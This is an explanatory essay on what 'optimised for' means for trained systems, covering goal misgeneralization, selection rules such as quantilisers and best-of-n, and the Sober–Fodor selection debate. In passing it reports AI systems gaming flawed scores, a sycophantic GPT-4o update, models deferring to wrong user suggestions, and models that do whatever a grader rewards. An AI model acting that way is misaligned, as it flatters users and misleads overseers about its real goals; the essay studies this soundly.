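# What a trained system was optimised for, and what that says about its goals

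## What is claimed when a trained system is said to be "for" something

A trained system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from an automated search rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Examples include language models, image classifiers and game-playing agents. Engineers choose a measure of success and a procedure that adjusts the program until it does well by that measure. Because nobody wrote the finished program's rules, and often nobody can work them out afterwards, people tend to describe such systems by an aim. They say that a chatbot "is optimised for" helpfulness, a game agent "is trying to" win, and a scanner "is supposed to" find tumours. Biologists similarly say that the heart is "for" pumping blood, although no engineer chose its measure of success. These phrases combine several claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

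A search process is any procedure that keeps, strengthens or discards candidates according to a score. A candidate is one way the finished system could have turned out, and the score is a number that measures how well it did. A neural network is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called parameters, and every setting of the parameters is a candidate. The simplest search is Guess and Check, which *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) compares with the usual method, gradient descent. Guess and Check draws networks at random and tests each on the training examples until one has an error below some threshold. Gradient descent keeps a single network and repeatedly adjusts it. At each step, it works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would help the score, then shifts all of them a little in the helpful direction. Because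 gradient descent never holds several networks at once, "candidate" has a looser meaning here and covers any setting on which the procedure could have ended. This looser meaning does little harm, since Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, showed that one equation describes both natural selection in a varied population and step-by-step changes to a single set of parameters.

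In reinforcement learning, the score comes from what the system does. An agent acts and receives a number called a reward, and the training procedure makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Developers of language models use this method late in training. They first train a network on an enormous body of text, which is called pre-training, and then refine it in what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls post-training. The reward at this stage may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure for ChatGPT, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. This is also a search process, but each step strengthens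 a tendency to respond in a certain way, not a whole finished system.

### Five claims in one sentence

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguished a system's purpose, which is what it is optimised to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimises for, if anything. Their example is a bottle cap. It has a purpose because a human designer searched through possible shapes for one that keeps water in a bottle, but it has no goal because it does no searching itself.

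That removes the crudest confusion, but "purpose" can still mean several things. The term "base objective", used for the criterion that training uses, covers both the formula that programmers wrote and the quantity that actually determined what was selected, and these can differ. Whether the system does well is a separate question, as is whether anyone has reason to want it to. So "this system is optimised for X" can mean at least five things: that X was the specified objective, that X was the selection score, that the system scores high on X, that it pursues X, or that it ought to achieve X.

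The specified objective is the loss, reward or score as the designers wrote it down. One finds it by reading the source code, a design note or a published paper, and a claim about it is true if it matches what is written there. For example, *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced CoinRun, a simple video game for testing learning agents, reports that the game's only reward is a fixed amount for collecting a coin. Collecting coins was therefore the specified objective of every agent trained on that reward, regardless of how the agent turned out.

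The selection score is the quantity that actually determined which candidates training kept or strengthened. Whether a claim about it is true depends only on the causal history of training, and designers can be wrong about that history. For example, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company had written a reward to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT, and that its models began to mention goblins and gremlins more and more often. Staff then compared outputs for the same tasks with and without those words. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the Nerdy reward tended to score the versions with those words higher, although nobody had written down a preference for goblins. OpenAI describes this part of the system as "explicitly optimized for a playful, nerdy style". This accurately describes what the designers specified but leaves out some of what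 their reward favoured.

To find out whether a system scores high on X, one runs it on a set of tests and counts its successes. This requires no knowledge of how the system came about, and a system may do very well at something that played no part in its training. "A perfect score" always means a perfect score on the tests used.

Pursuit is harder to establish because it is a disposition, a fact about what the system would do across a range of circumstances, including many that never arise. A system's pursued goal is the outcome that its own behaviour is organised to bring about, and this may never show in the situations that people happened to test. Two systems can also give the same outputs for different reasons. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out that a model that does what its designers intended and a model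 that does whatever it believes its grader rewards can look identical while the grader is checking. Some systems, such as a bottle cap, pursue nothing, because they do not adjust their behaviour to bring about an outcome when circumstances change. Pursuit in this everyday sense requires less than being an "optimiser", a word Hubinger and colleagues reserve for a system that internally searches through options and ranks them by an objective it represents explicitly.

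The claim that a system ought to achieve X rests on a norm, which may come from someone's intention, a promise to customers, a law or a moral reason. In *Claude's Constitution*, for example, Anthropic sets out the values and conduct it wants from its Claude models, and acknowledges that their behaviour may not always match and that some of its intentions may fail. If the models fell short, it would be false to say that they behave as the document describes, but the document would still set a norm for them. Anthropic also uses the document in training, so the same text is part of the models' causal history. Even so, reading it establishes only what Anthropic wants, and finding out what the training did requires other evidence.

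A model can score well without following its developer's norms. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had generally done well on the company's standard tests and that users in a small trial had liked. But the update flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, which OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days.

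### A thousand game controllers

An invented example makes the five claims easier to distinguish. Some designers want a controller for a game like CoinRun, a program that reads the screen and chooses the next button to press. In every training level, the character starts on the left and a coin lies at the right end, with obstacles in between. The designers want a controller that seeks the coin. They write down "collect the coin" as the objective, and the game scores each controller by the share of training levels in which its character touches the coin.

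The search can choose among 1,000 candidates. Three of them head for the coin. Another 27 run right and clear the obstacles, wherever the coin is. Because the coin is always at the right end, all 30 collect it every time and get a perfect score. The other 970 have lower scores, each different from the others.

The scores don't favour the three over the 27. The candidate a search ends on depends on how the search breaks ties among the 30 and on how likely each was to begin with. Suppose it ends on one of the right-runners. The table lists the five claims for that controller, first with "collecting the coin" as X and then with "reaching the right end".

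| Claim about the right-runner | X = collecting the coin | X = reaching the right end |
|---|---|---|
| X was the specified objective | True; the designers wrote it down | False |
| X was the selection score | True; the game counted contacts with the coin | False, although counting arrivals would have given every controller the same number |
| The system scores high on X | True on the training levels | True on the training levels |
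| The system pursues X | False | Undecided; it may have a destination or only a habit of pressing "right" |
| The system ought to achieve X | True by the designers' standard | False by the designers' standard |

The claim that this controller "is optimised for collecting coins" is true in four senses and false in the fifth, which concerns the controller's goal.

If the story were slightly different, some of the other claims could be true while others were false. Suppose a programmer had taken a shortcut and made the game give the reward whenever the character touched the right-hand wall, because the coin always lies beside it. The design note would still give coin collection as the specified objective, but the selection score would measure reaching the wall. All 1,000 scores would stay the same, so the training results could not reveal the error. Or suppose the designers had run out of time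 and chosen one of the 970. Coin collection would still be both the specified objective and the selection score, but the controller would not be especially good at it.

The norm, meaning what people want from the controller, can also change on its own. Suppose a second team wants a controller to test whether the levels are passable from end to end, and uses the coin score because it is already there. For this team, the controller ought to be a right-runner rather than a coin-seeker, even though the candidates, the scores and the controller's behaviour are the same as before.

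### What each claim predicts when the coin is elsewhere

These claims lead to different expectations if the coin is moved to a ledge in the middle of the level and the way to the right end stays open. The distinction between them may seem unimportant as long as the coin stays at the right end.

Someone who knows the specified objective can predict that the designers' rule would give nothing to a character that runs past the ledge in the new levels, but not whether the character will run past. Predicting that requires knowing what the controller pursues. A coin-seeker turns off towards the ledge, and a right-runner carries on below it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021), real agents given this test generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level.

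The selection score affects what more training would do. If the game counts contacts with the coin, further training on levels like the new one will lower the scores of the 27 right-runners and leave the three coin-seekers with the highest scores. If the programmer took the shortcut with the wall, the same training will favour the right-runners, since a character that stops at the ledge never reaches the wall. A team that wants to repair its controller by training it longer therefore has to know which quantity its score tracks, and it can't learn this by rereading the design note.

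Past high scores give reason to expect high scores only on levels that resemble the old ones in whatever respect mattered to the controller's performance, and the scores do not show which respect that was. New measurements can mislead too. In *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent still got the coin in 59.13% of levels after the coin had moved, but a baseline that pressed "right" and its two diagonals at random got it in 55.50%. The agent's small lead may reflect only skill at staying alive, and the agent ran on past coins that it had missed.

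The norm determines what counts as a fault, but it doesn't predict how the character will move. When the right-runner passes under the ledge, the first team has a defective controller and the second team has a working one.

Researchers have run a similar test on language models. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded it only for correct answers. Except in runs without suggestions, each question came with a user's suggested answer, and the researchers varied how often it was right. They then tested the trained models on 512 questions where the suggestion was always wrong, which was the equivalent of moving the coin. Models trained on suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one, and changed their answer when the wrong suggestion changed. When the training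 suggestions had been right only 10% or 25% of the time, or there had been none, suggestions had almost no effect on the model's answers by the end of training.

Every version of that experiment used the same reward, so "optimised for correct answers" is an equally true description of how each model was trained. A teacher would learn almost nothing from that description about whether a model will keep giving the right answer when a pupil proposes a wrong one.

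## How strongly a search selects: argmax, quantilisation and sampling

Two searches can use the same score and differ greatly in how strongly they select. One may keep the best of a million candidates, while the other discards the worst tenth and picks at random from the rest. People would call both results "optimised" for the score, although the second search barely differs from picking at random from all the candidates.

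The base distribution gives the probability of each candidate before the score has any influence. For a neural network, it might be the distribution from which programmers draw the random starting parameters. For a language model in post-training, it is usually the distribution of responses the model gave before that training. Let D(a) be the base probability of a candidate a, and U(a) its score.

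### What each selection rule guarantees

Argmax is the strictest rule. It chooses a candidate with the highest score, so if we know that a search used argmax, we can infer that no alternative in the candidate set scored higher. If one candidate alone has the highest score, argmax always chooses it, even if its probability under D is one in a trillion. Argmax doesn't specify which of several tied candidates to choose, and it guarantees nothing about candidates outside the set. It is also seldom feasible. The small image classifier in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) has 75,958 parameters, each with only two possible values, and an argmax search would still have to compare 2^75,958 networks.

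Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a more lenient rule, the quantiliser, for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper*, the institute's announcement, describes it as a random choice from the top n% of actions. A q-quantiliser, with q between 0 and 1, ranks the candidates by score, keeps the top fraction q and draws from that fraction in proportion to the base distribution. The fraction is a share of base probability, which is the same as a share of the candidates only when all of them are equally likely. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a formal definition that amounts to this:

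Q(a) = D(a)/q if a scores above the cut-off, and Q(a) = 0 if a scores below it.

A candidate exactly at the cut-off receives the remaining probability. The rule reproduces the base distribution when q = 1, and approaches argmax over the candidates with nonzero base probability as q shrinks towards 0. A system chosen by a 0.1-quantiliser is in the top tenth, but it may be anywhere within it.

Best-of-n sampling draws n candidates from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest score. Developers use it with language models, where the candidates are answers to a prompt and the score is a reward. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability that a candidate a wins. Let F(a) be the chance that a single draw scores no higher than a, and F⁻(a) the chance that it scores strictly lower. All n draws score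 no higher than a with probability F(a)^n, and all of them score strictly lower with probability F⁻(a)^n. If no two candidates share a score, a therefore wins with probability F(a)^n − F⁻(a)^n.

A 0.1-quantiliser always returns something from the top tenth. Best-of-10 has a weaker guarantee: its pick scores at least as well as nine other random draws. All ten draws miss the top tenth with probability 0.9^10, so best-of-10 returns something from outside it about 35% of the time.

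Exponential weighting multiplies each base probability by e^(U(a)/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. A larger β makes selection more lenient. With β = 0.1, a lead of 0.5 in score multiplies a candidate's odds against a rival by e^5, or about 148, while with β = 1 the same lead multiplies them by only 1.65. The rule never eliminates a candidate completely, so knowing that it selected a system supports only probabilistic claims about that system.

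The same formula describes the ideal result of a common way of training language models. Developers often maximise the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model. This divergence is the average, over the new model's responses, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each response has become. Subtracting it discourages the new model from drifting far from the original. To see why the best trade-off is exponential weighting, let P be the new model's distribution, W the exponentially weighted one and Z the total by which W was rescaled. Writing out the definitions gives

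expected reward − β·KL(P, D) = β·ln Z − β·KL(P, W).

Z doesn't depend on P. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions match, so the left side is largest when P equals W. Real training may stop short of this optimum.

Local searches, including gradient descent, guarantee much less. They move from one candidate to a slightly better neighbour. If they run until no small change helps, we can infer that nearby candidates are no better, but we can't infer anything about distant ones. *The ground of optimization*, an essay on what counts as an optimising process, uses the example of a ball in a valley with several low points. Where the ball comes to rest depends on where it started, and the starting points that lead to a given resting place form its basin of attraction. A much better candidate may have a tiny basin, so that the search reaches it from hardly any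 starting point. Engineers also often stop training early, so even nearby candidates may be better.

### How common a rare trait can become

A quantiliser can make a rare candidate more common, but only by a limited factor. The kept candidates together had base probability q, and their new probabilities have to add up to one, so the rule divides each of them by q. It reduces the discarded candidates to zero, and it gives a candidate at the cut-off no more than its own D(a)/q. For every candidate, then,

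Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

The same limit applies to any trait, because a trait's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the candidates that share it. A 0.01-quantiliser can make a trait at most 100 times as common as it was before selection.

The bound can also help rule out explanations for a trait. Suppose that one candidate in 10,000 has the trait under the base distribution, and that the search was a quantiliser with q = 1/100. At most 1% of the results can then have the trait. If 99% of the finished systems have it, one round of selection at that strength cannot explain why. Either q was about 1/9,900 or smaller, or the trait's base frequency was at least 0.99% rather than 0.01%, or something else produced the trait. Several rounds of selection could also be responsible, since their factors multiply. Two rounds at q = 1/100, with the second starting from the results of the first, can raise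 a trait's frequency by a factor of up to 10,000.

Best-of-n has a similar limit. The winner can have the trait only if at least one of the n draws had it, and the chance of that is at most n times the base rate. Best-of-100 therefore can't lift a one-in-10,000 trait above 1% either. Exponential weighting can multiply a trait's probability by at most e^((highest score − lowest score)/β), while argmax has no limit. A trait may stay far below these ceilings if it has no connection with the score. It may also become more common without raising the score, because it occurs alongside something that does.

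Taylor wanted the bound for a different purpose, to limit the damage from a badly chosen score. Suppose that each action does some hidden harm, never below zero, that the score leaves out. Since no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, the expected harm can't exceed 1/q times its value under the base distribution. For a 0.1-quantiliser, as MIRI noted, the limit is ten times. The bound is reassuring if the base distribution consists of ordinary human actions that do little hidden harm, but it is of little use if disasters are already fairly common in that distribution. Taylor also showed that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games.

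Carey pointed out that the guarantee depends on a limit to how good the unstated consequences can be. Without that limit, large hidden benefits in some demonstrations could offset terrible hidden harms in others, so the average would look harmless even though a quantiliser might discard the beneficial actions and keep the harmful ones. Carey tested the method in three simulated games with deliberately poor scores. One rewarded a car for being far to the right instead of for finishing quickly, and another rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward. In the third, a pinball player could run up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. Reinforcement learning agents exploited the scores in all three games. Quantilisers that imitated the higher-scoring human demonstrations did better than those agents on the true measure. But plain imitation of all the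 demonstrations did slightly better still in the car and pinball games, and only a 0.01-quantiliser in the hopping game clearly beat it. The theoretical guarantee covered pinball but not the hopping game. These small experiments from 2019 give modest support to the idea that mild selection on a bad score does less harm than strong selection.

One can approximate a quantiliser by sampling repeatedly from a generative model and keeping a high-scoring output. According to the post *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, this takes about 1/q samples and improves the result by only log₂(1/q) bits, so roughly a thousand samples give ten bits.

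### Measuring the pressure

The KL divergence also measures how far a selection rule moves the results from the base distribution. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A 0.1-quantiliser makes every result it can return ten times more likely than it was under the base distribution, so its divergence is ln 10, or about 2.30 nats.

Best-of-10 has a lower divergence, although it too can make a candidate at most ten times as likely. If the candidates are ranked from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, a candidate at rank u becomes 10·u⁹ times as likely as before. This factor is nearly ten at the very top but only about a fiftieth at the midpoint. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the winners, which equals ln 10 plus nine times the winners' average ln u. That average is −1/10, so the divergence is ln 10 − 0.9, or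 1.40 nats. For any n, the formula is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper limit. It is exact when scores vary continuously and draws never tie, and nearly exact when the same output is unlikely to turn up twice among the n draws. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-n almost always returns the good one when n is large, but this makes that output at most twice as likely as before, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula's value grows without limit as n increases, and at n = 1,000 it is almost nine times that maximum.

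The comparison between the rules also depends on which distribution the divergence is averaged over. If it is averaged over the base distribution, the divergence of a 0.1-quantiliser is infinite, because the rule excludes nine-tenths of that distribution. For best-of-10, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a limit of 10 − 1 − ln 10, or 6.70 nats. A single figure for "optimisation pressure" does not distinguish between making an output rare and ruling it out.

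In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed a way to measure how much optimisation a single outcome reflects. The measure, in bits, is the base-two logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability of getting an outcome at least as good without optimisation. If that probability is one in 1,024, the outcome scores ten bits. The second best of eight equally likely outcomes scores two bits, because two of the eight are at least that good.

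The number of bits is defined only relative to a base distribution. In the earlier example of 1,000 game controllers, 30 have a perfect score. If all 1,000 are equally likely, a perfect controller represents log₂(1,000/30), or 5.06 bits. Suppose instead that the programmers start from a network that already tends to press "right", so that half of the base probability lies on right-runners. The same controller then represents less than one bit.

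One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 post that reviews such proposals, argued that finding the right default distribution is practically the whole problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so a measure gives odd results if it ignores the surroundings. But if it includes them, someone has to decide what would have happened by default. Another commenter worried that an observer who could predict everything would find no optimisation anywhere. A defender replied that the measure depends on how surprising the outcome would be if no optimiser existed, whatever the observer actually believes. This answers the worry about prediction, but someone still has to choose which unoptimised world to use for comparison.

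Yudkowsky's measure also leaves out effort. One reader of the original essay objected that reaching an equally rare height takes a more capable climber in a landscape with many hills than in one with a single hill. Yudkowsky agreed, but replied that the measure concerns the size of the target, not how hard it is for a particular search method to reach. The same reply applies to a complaint that the measure ignores the number of trials. Anyone who wants to know how much computing a search needed has to measure that separately.

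To judge whether selection took place, one has to compare how likely the actual result is with selection and without it, and the number of bits alone is not enough to do this. For example, if every plausible optimiser would have achieved at least 100 bits, a ten-bit result is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance alone would do as well only once in 1,024 tries.

Since the measure uses only the order of outcomes, the middle of three outcomes gets the same score whether it is barely better than the worst or almost as good as the best. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers accounting for the size of the differences by measuring utility, a number for how good an outcome is, from the worst possible outcome. Adding a dreadful outcome that never occurs then changes the result. Another proposal, by John Wentworth, translates utility directly into bits, but utility has no natural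 scale, and doubling the scale doubles the bits. The post ends without a satisfactory measure. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* adds that rankings are hard to combine over time, because one can select the rank at a particular moment but cannot add ranks from different moments.

*The ground of optimization* defines optimisation by robustness, without using base probabilities. It counts a system as optimising if it tends to move towards a small set of states from many starting points and keeps doing so after a disturbance. A program that calculates the square root of two by gradient descent qualifies, because it recovers if someone overwrites its current estimate. This definition describes the search while it runs, but the odds of getting one finished system rather than another come from the base distribution and the selection rule.

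### The thousand controllers again

The 1,000 controllers included three perfect coin-seekers and 27 perfect right-runners. If every candidate is equally likely at the start and ties break at random, the rules give these results:

| Selection rule | Coin-seekers | Right-runners | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 2.7% | 97% |
| 0.1-quantiliser | 3% | 27% | 70% |
| Best-of-10 | 2.6% | 23.6% | 73.7% |
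| Best-of-100 | 9.5% | 85.7% | 4.8% |
| Argmax | 10% | 90% | 0% |

The quantiliser keeps 100 controllers, of which 30 are perfect. Best-of-10 has a probability of 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26%, of drawing at least one perfect controller.

Stronger selection makes a perfect score far more likely, but the ratio of coin-seekers to right-runners is one to nine in every row. Each rule multiplies a candidate's base probability by a factor that depends on its score, and the two types have the same score, so the factor cancels out of their ratio. The same is true of exponential weighting for any β. A team that wants a coin-seeker and uses argmax should expect to get a right-runner nine times out of ten, and a stricter search on these levels won't improve the odds.

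A different base distribution would change how often argmax produces each type. If each coin-seeker were nine times as likely at the start as each right-runner, argmax would produce the two types equally often. Programmers can change the base distribution through the network's design, its starting parameters or earlier training on something else.

Local search is the exception, because tied controllers may have basins of attraction of very different sizes. The search passes through imperfect controllers, and their scores influence which type it reaches. Gradient descent might turn the one-in-ten chance into one in two, or one in a thousand. We therefore need experiments to find out whether base probabilities are a good guide to the result of real training.

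### Does gradient descent act like random sampling?

Guess and Check is a quantiliser when it requires a perfect fit to the training examples. Its q is the share of random networks that fit perfectly, and it samples from those networks in proportion to the base distribution. According to the volume hypothesis, gradient descent usually ends on the same kinds of network, because networks that do well on new data take up most of the space of networks that fit the training data. If so, one could learn what training tends to produce by studying random networks.

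Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, made an early and influential comparison between random networks that fit the training data and networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each adjustment from a small batch of examples. They trained between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment and counted how often each labelling of a set of test examples came up. Then they estimated how often each labelling would come up among random networks with no training errors. The probabilities of different labellings varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude, and the two methods broadly agreed on which were likely. This held for several network designs and several variants of gradient descent. Smaller differences remained, and settings such as the batch size affected them.

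The comparison depended on an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks. Direct sampling avoids this but soon becomes impractical as examples are added, since labelling by coin toss would fit 32 examples only about once in 4.3 billion tries. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) sampled random networks directly and compared them with trained ones on up to 32 examples. The random networks did worse on new data. A later study by Yang and colleagues used much more training data and estimated the densities of networks with methods from molecular physics. Its results mostly supported the volume hypothesis.

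Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement between earlier results. They explored the possible networks with a random walk that increasingly avoids combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited. The corrections needed to spread its visits evenly provide an estimate of how many networks have each combination, including very rare ones. They tested three network designs on two image datasets, using 30, 300 and 600 training images, and found that the advantage of gradient learning over random sampling generally shrank as the data grew. This is the best available reconciliation of the earlier results, but the largest network had only 151,862 parameters, each limited to two values, while large language models have billions of parameters that can each take many values.

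Other work suggests why the answer may depend on the network. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* proved, for a simplified model called matrix factorisation, that Guess and Check does better on new data as networks become deeper, but not as they become wider. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) measured the size of the region of similarly behaving networks around a trained one. The region was smaller for networks deliberately trained to do badly on new data, as the hypothesis predicts. But a small region isn't decisive, because many small regions with similar behaviour can add up to a large share, as *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) notes.

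The choice of local search also affects what is learned. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compared plain gradient descent with Adam, a variant that adapts the step size for each parameter, on an artificial task with two classes of points. Plain gradient descent separated the classes with a straight line, while Adam found a curved boundary closer to the best possible one. The examples, the network and the score were the same, so neither the specified objective nor the base distribution accounts for the difference. Mingard and colleagues had found only slight differences between Adam and its relatives on images of handwritten digits, which suggests the gap is large on some tasks and negligible on others.

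Noise can bring gradient descent closer to exponential weighting, one of the formal rules. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) considered an idealised version that adds random noise at each step. If it runs for long enough, the probability of ending on a given setting of the parameters is proportional to e^(−C/T), where C is the training loss and T is the strength of the noise. This is exponential weighting with the negative loss as the score. The chance of ending in a particular valley of the loss then depends on its width as well as its depth, so the run can be more likely to end in a broad valley than in a slightly deeper but narrow one. Ordinary training runs stop long before this limit, and their noise is less regular.

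For small networks with plenty of data, random sampling is a fair first guide to what gradient descent produces. It can be misleading when there is little data, or when two variants of gradient descent give different results on the same task. The evidence does not, in any of these cases, justify treating a trained network as the argmax over everything its design could express.

Even when a search finds the highest-scoring candidate, that candidate is optimal only relative to the data and the set of candidates searched. In a 2025 post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, Jessica Hullman objected to calling a setting optimal just because it did best on one sample, since collecting the data again would produce a different winner. Hullman would keep the word for methods with a known relationship to the true values across imagined repetitions of the data collection. The choice of candidates can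 also limit the result. If the designers of the game controller had used a program too simple to represent coin-seeking, every candidate with a perfect score would be a right-runner. Argmax would always return one of them, so the designers would have had no chance of getting the controller they wanted.

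## Which property of the system was selected for

When a search keeps a controller, it keeps all of the controller's properties, including those that made no difference to its score. In *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (2010), the philosopher Elliott Sober uses a child's toy to separate the properties that mattered from those that were kept along with them. The toy holds a stack of discs with holes that are large in the top disc and smaller further down. The balls inside come in three sizes, and balls of the same size are the same colour. When someone shakes the toy, the smallest balls, which are all green, fall to the bottom.

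There was selection of green balls and of small balls, which were the same balls, because they got through the holes and the others didn't. But there was selection only for smallness, because the balls' size let them through and their colour had no effect. Sober's earlier paper *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008) defines the terms for living things. There is selection for a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better than those with the alternatives present in the population. There is selection of a trait if the organisms that have it do better on average, for whatever reason. For trained systems, we can replace "survive and reproduce" with "be kept or strengthened by the search".

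The causal claim implies that a small red ball would have reached the bottom and a large green one would not, although neither case occurred. Biologists test such claims by separating traits that normally go together. For example, hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. To find out which effect helped animals survive, one could muffle the noise in some animals and stop the pumping in others. Geneticists do much the same when they disable one of two genes that always occur together, then the other, then both.

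### Which extra level favours coin-seeking

In the invented game with 1,000 controllers, touching the coin and reaching the right end always go together. The game counts contacts with the coin, so there was selection for touching it but only selection of reaching the end. Without the coins, every score would fall to zero, although just as many characters would reach the end.

Coin-seeking and right-running are both dispositions that lead to contact with the coin. Three controllers touched it because they headed for it, and 27 touched it because they ran right. Each disposition caused the controllers that had it to score better than the other 970, and neither gave an advantage over the other, so right-running was not just a by-product of selection for coin-seeking. Sober's definition compares a trait with the alternatives present, so there was selection for coin-seeking over falling into pits,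 but not over right-running.

To favour coin-seeking over right-running, the designers need a training level where the two score differently, such as the earlier one with the coin on a ledge. A level with the coin on the ground halfway along would not work, because right-runners would pick it up in passing. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls levels that separate the true goal from a substitute "distinguishing" levels.

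The effect of one such level depends on how strongly the search selects. Argmax would now always return a coin-seeker, instead of one time in ten. With best-of-100 sampling, the chance of a coin-seeker would rise from 9.5% to about 26%. With a 0.1-quantiliser, the chance would stay at 3%, provided the right-runners were still among the top 100 controllers. They would score lower than the coin-seekers, but the search would keep them as often as before.

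Experiments with real agents suggest that a few distinguishing levels can greatly change what an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues found that agents were much better at going for the coin when just 2% of training levels had it in a random place. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level could then find them anywhere. But Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese placed at random within a region around the top right corner of a maze. The agents still relied on the location unless that region was quite large, even though heading for the corner didn't always lead to the cheese. A small or occasional advantage in score may therefore not be enough to change what an agent learns.

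The ledge level also does not favour a controller that heads for coins over one that heads for any round yellow object. That would require a level containing a round yellow object that isn't a coin.

### Fodor's objection

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection cannot favour one of two traits over the other if exactly the same organisms have both. Philosophers call such traits coextensive. *Against Darwinism* gives the example of a pond where every black dot flying around is a fly, so a frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at black dots will eat equally well. Anyone who says there was selection for snapping at flies rather than at black dots has to claim that frogs would have fared differently if most of the dots had been pellets. Fodor asked what could make such a claim true and considered two answers.

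One answer is that the selector's purpose determines which property was selected for. Fodor imagines a grandmother who breeds zinnias to sell at the market. She selects for price, not large roots, because she cares about price, even if the flowers with large roots happen to fetch the best prices. But evolution has no mind, so it has no purpose. The other answer is that laws about which traits win determine what was selected for. Fodor thought such laws unlikely, because whether it is better to be large or small depends on everything else about the animal and its surroundings. He concluded that the theory of natural selection cannot explain why populations have the traits they do.

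In a footnote, Fodor compares "selected for" with the behaviourists' "reinforced". The objection would therefore apply to reinforcement learning as well, and there would be no fact about whether training favoured touching the coin or reaching the right end.

Sober replied that "selection for" describes a cause, and something can be a cause without anyone having it in mind. Fodor had accepted that the structure of the toy determines which property it sorts by, and Sober asked why mechanisms in nature could not likewise determine which property is selected for. Sober also gave examples of the general laws that Fodor doubted. One, from the biologist R. A. Fisher, is that a surplus of males leads to selection for having daughters if the population mates at random and sons and daughters take equal resources to raise.

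Fodor later wrote a book on the subject with Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini. By Sober's account, they accepted that scientists can find out which of two correlated traits causes an animal to reproduce more, but denied that natural selection can distinguish them. Sober answered that it doesn't need to, because if a trait causes greater reproductive success, there is by definition selection for it. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini also objected that whether the toy sorts for small balls or for large ones depends on what its user wants, since someone sifting flour keeps what falls through and someone panning for gold keeps what stays behind. Sober agreed that the user decides which end counts as success, but pointed out that the toy sorts by size, not colour, in either case.

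Sober's reply is stronger, and it is easier to defend for training than for evolution, because engineers can read the code that computes the score, change one thing and run the search again. Fodor was right, though, that selection cannot control for confounding factors as a laboratory scientist does. In the coin game, for example, someone has to add the level that separates the two dispositions.

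Training also differs from evolution in having someone like the grandmother, so it is easy to confuse what the engineers had in mind with what caused outputs to score well. The OpenAI staff who rewarded a "Nerdy" personality did not have goblins in mind, yet their reward tended to give higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins than to outputs that didn't. This doesn't settle whether there was selection for goblins, because the outputs may have differed in other ways too. A stricter test would change only the words about goblins and score the outputs again.

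### Several true descriptions of one process

Some philosophers have used Sober's distinction to work out what a frog's brain state represents. They argue that the frog's visual system was selected for detecting flies, because frogs would have evolved to detect flies by some other sign if flies had not looked like black dots. Artiga (2011) reviews this argument and an influential objection to it by Goode and Griffiths in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*.

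Goode and Griffiths pointed out that the same reasoning leads to an absurd result. If flies had not improved frogs' fitness, frogs would have evolved to catch something else that did. By that logic, every such system in nature detects "fitness-enhancing things". They gave the example of a polar bear's coat, which is both warm and heavy. We can sensibly ask whether the coat was selected for warmth or for weight, and the answer is warmth. Asking whether it was selected for warmth or for enhancing fitness makes no sense, because being warm is how the coat enhances fitness. In their view, these descriptions belong to different levels of explanation, and both can be true.

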